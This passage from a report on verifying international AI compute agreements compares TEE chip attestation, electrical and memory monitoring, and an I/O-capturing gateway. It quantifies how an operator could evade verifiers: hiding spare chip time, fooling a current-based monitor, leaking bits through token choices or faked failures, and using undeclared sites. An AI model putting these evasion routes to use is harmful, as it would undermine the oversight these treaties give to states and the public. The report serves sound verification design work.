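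Error rates also depend on the type of cheating. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports a small test on a model with 0.6 billion weights, in which its best arrangement of checks detected a swapped model and compressed weights 100% of the time. When the cheater skipped every second layer, the detection rate in one version of the test ranged from 0.011% to 98.7%, depending on how the checks were arranged. For models on someone else's servers, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports that its method caught an average of 92.5% of swaps within one model family, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

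If each of 3,000 checks had a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest operator would face about 30 false accusations. The verifier would have to recheck those runs with more tokens or under exact conditions. Even a real mismatch may have a commercial explanation, since compressing a model is a common way to save money. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs inconsistent with the published weights.

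### Accounting for every chip with TEEs

Gloria Z would build on the TEEs already in servers. Companies use them to sell private AI services, so much of the equipment could come from commercial products. Every chip in the data center would have to attest that it was running approved software, which would log the chip's workloads and the computation they used. Further checks would be used to find chips doing anything else.

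Compute accounting is one way to check for missing runs. Scher and Thiergart describe subtracting all the declared and verified work from the data center's capacity and checking whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could use electricity meters on each server to measure how long the chips were busy.

Converting declared work into chip time is difficult. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5 × 10²⁵. Efficiency also varies. Suppose the verifier assumes that declared work runs at 40% of peak speed, but the operator secretly reaches 44%. The operator then finishes the work in 91% of the expected time and has the equivalent of about 900 GPUs to spare. To rule out hidden use of even 1% of the chip time, the verifier would have to distinguish 40% from 40.4%.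 Baker and colleagues also note that an honest operator whose efficiency is lower than assumed cannot account for all its chip time.

Electrical measurements could show what kind of work the chips were doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a monitor that learns the current drawn by declared work and raises an alarm when the current looks unfamiliar. With a complete set of examples, it missed none of 188 episodes of hidden training. In another test, the monitor had learned only from text generation, but its alarm threshold was set using examples that also included idle GPUs. It missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The verifier would therefore need to test such a monitor regularly with hidden runs it already knows about.

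The verifier can also use memory checks, which ask a GPU for a quick calculation on a random part of the approved weights. A GPU that doesn't hold them cannot answer in time. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) estimates that reading a server's own main memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. But according to the draft, nobody has yet shown that a timing test over the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

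Proving that the approved model is present also does not show what the rest of the memory holds. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, so a 140 GB model leaves 500 GB for other uses. The server normally uses this space for customers' conversations, but training a model with a billion weights could take as little as 12 GB for the weights and optimizer values. To leave no room for anything else, the verifier could fill all the memory with random data and test random positions. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a group of servers, or hours if it included their disks, so the operator could not do it continuously.

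This approach works only if the chips and the manufacturers' keys are trustworthy. Gloria Z says researchers have tested verification protocols only with a small model inside a CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE). *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a TEE that checks part of a GPU's work. The check caught every error the researchers introduced, raised no false alarms, and ran 11 to 20 times faster than repeating the work. Such a check shows that the GPU did the declared work correctly, but it could still do other work between requests.

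*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a dedicated processor that would issue receipts for what each AI chip processed, much like workload certificates. It acknowledges that an operator might run extra computation by disguising it as training data. Gloria Z, who is optimistic about TEEs overall, lists completeness among the problems with "no settled design".

### Capturing traffic instead of trusting chips

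Cankaya starts from the opposite assumption, that two rival states will never agree to trust the same complex chip. The system overview cites researchers who built a backdoor into a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. It also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

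The verifier would therefore monitor the cables and ignore what the servers report about themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four colleagues, describes a gateway for this. The paper and the system overview together give the following procedure.

1. All traffic between the data center and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway replaces free fields in the packet headers with random numbers that both parties helped to generate. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, which limits hidden signals in their timing.
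3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the contents.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator enters the matching contents into an isolated group of computers at the data center.
5. Computers trusted by the different parties repeat the declared work and check that it produces the captured traffic. They release a short verdict only if they agree.

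Each party can watch the other's devices through optical splitters, which copy the light in a fiber. A simple splitter is two glass fibers fused together, so inspectors can confirm under a microscope that it contains no electronics.

The captured traffic makes random checks useful again. A hidden run has no record, but any of its results that leave the data center pass through the gateway, and the operator has to explain them as the output of declared work. The operator could still keep the results inside the data center and might later use them to improve a declared model.

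Some results could also leave unnoticed. If the verifier tolerates rounding differences, the operator can choose among several acceptable tokens and so hide about 0.1 bits in each. Using the paper's figure of 2,000 tokens per GPU per second, the declared data center could leak

10,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 2 million bits a second

in the worst case. At that rate, a 140 GB model would take about six and a half days to leak. An optimizer of 10,000 characters, or 80,000 bits, would take 0.04 seconds.

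Exact recomputation would close most of this channel, but the operator could still fake hardware failures. Each fake failure can send about 13 bits, because the operator chooses where to cut off a response of up to 8,000 tokens. At normal rates, the declared data center would have roughly five failures a day, enough to send about 60 bits. Sending the optimizer's code this way would take three and a half years, but one failure could reveal which of four optimizers worked best.

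The approach requires strict physical security, because data could bypass the gateway over an unmonitored radio signal or power line. The operator must also store the traffic and run its servers in a way the parties can recompute. Nobody has yet built the gateway in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built faster devices that clean packet headers, so speed may not be the main obstacle.

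Training is a bigger obstacle for an agreement on AI research. Cankaya's exact recomputation covers only inference, and common training software does some additions in an order that varies between runs, although repeatable versions exist. A commenter on the system overview objected that exact replay would require control over every part of the software. Cankaya replied that identical results under fixed conditions are the norm, at least for inference, and the commenter accepted this but called training the harder half. Cankaya told another reader that it probably makes sense to start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. Those audits would miss the optimizer sweep, which discarded its models and kept only the results.

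The commenter who objected to exact replay also warned that a cheater could hide among false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. The system overview lists a cheater, a software error and a stray cosmic ray as possible causes of a mismatch. It calls for an agreed procedure to tell them apart but doesn't specify one.

The two approaches can work together. Gloria Z also considers a gateway with random audits, and Cankaya treats memory checks as an optional extra. Logs from TEEs could cover work whose results never leave the building if the chips can be trusted, and the gateway could catch a large stolen model even if the chips can't be trusted.

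Neither approach covers a data center that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya calls this a very important problem that must be solved first, and considers it more political than technical. A hidden site would need only 100 GPUs, or about 13 servers, to finish the optimizer sweep in half a day.
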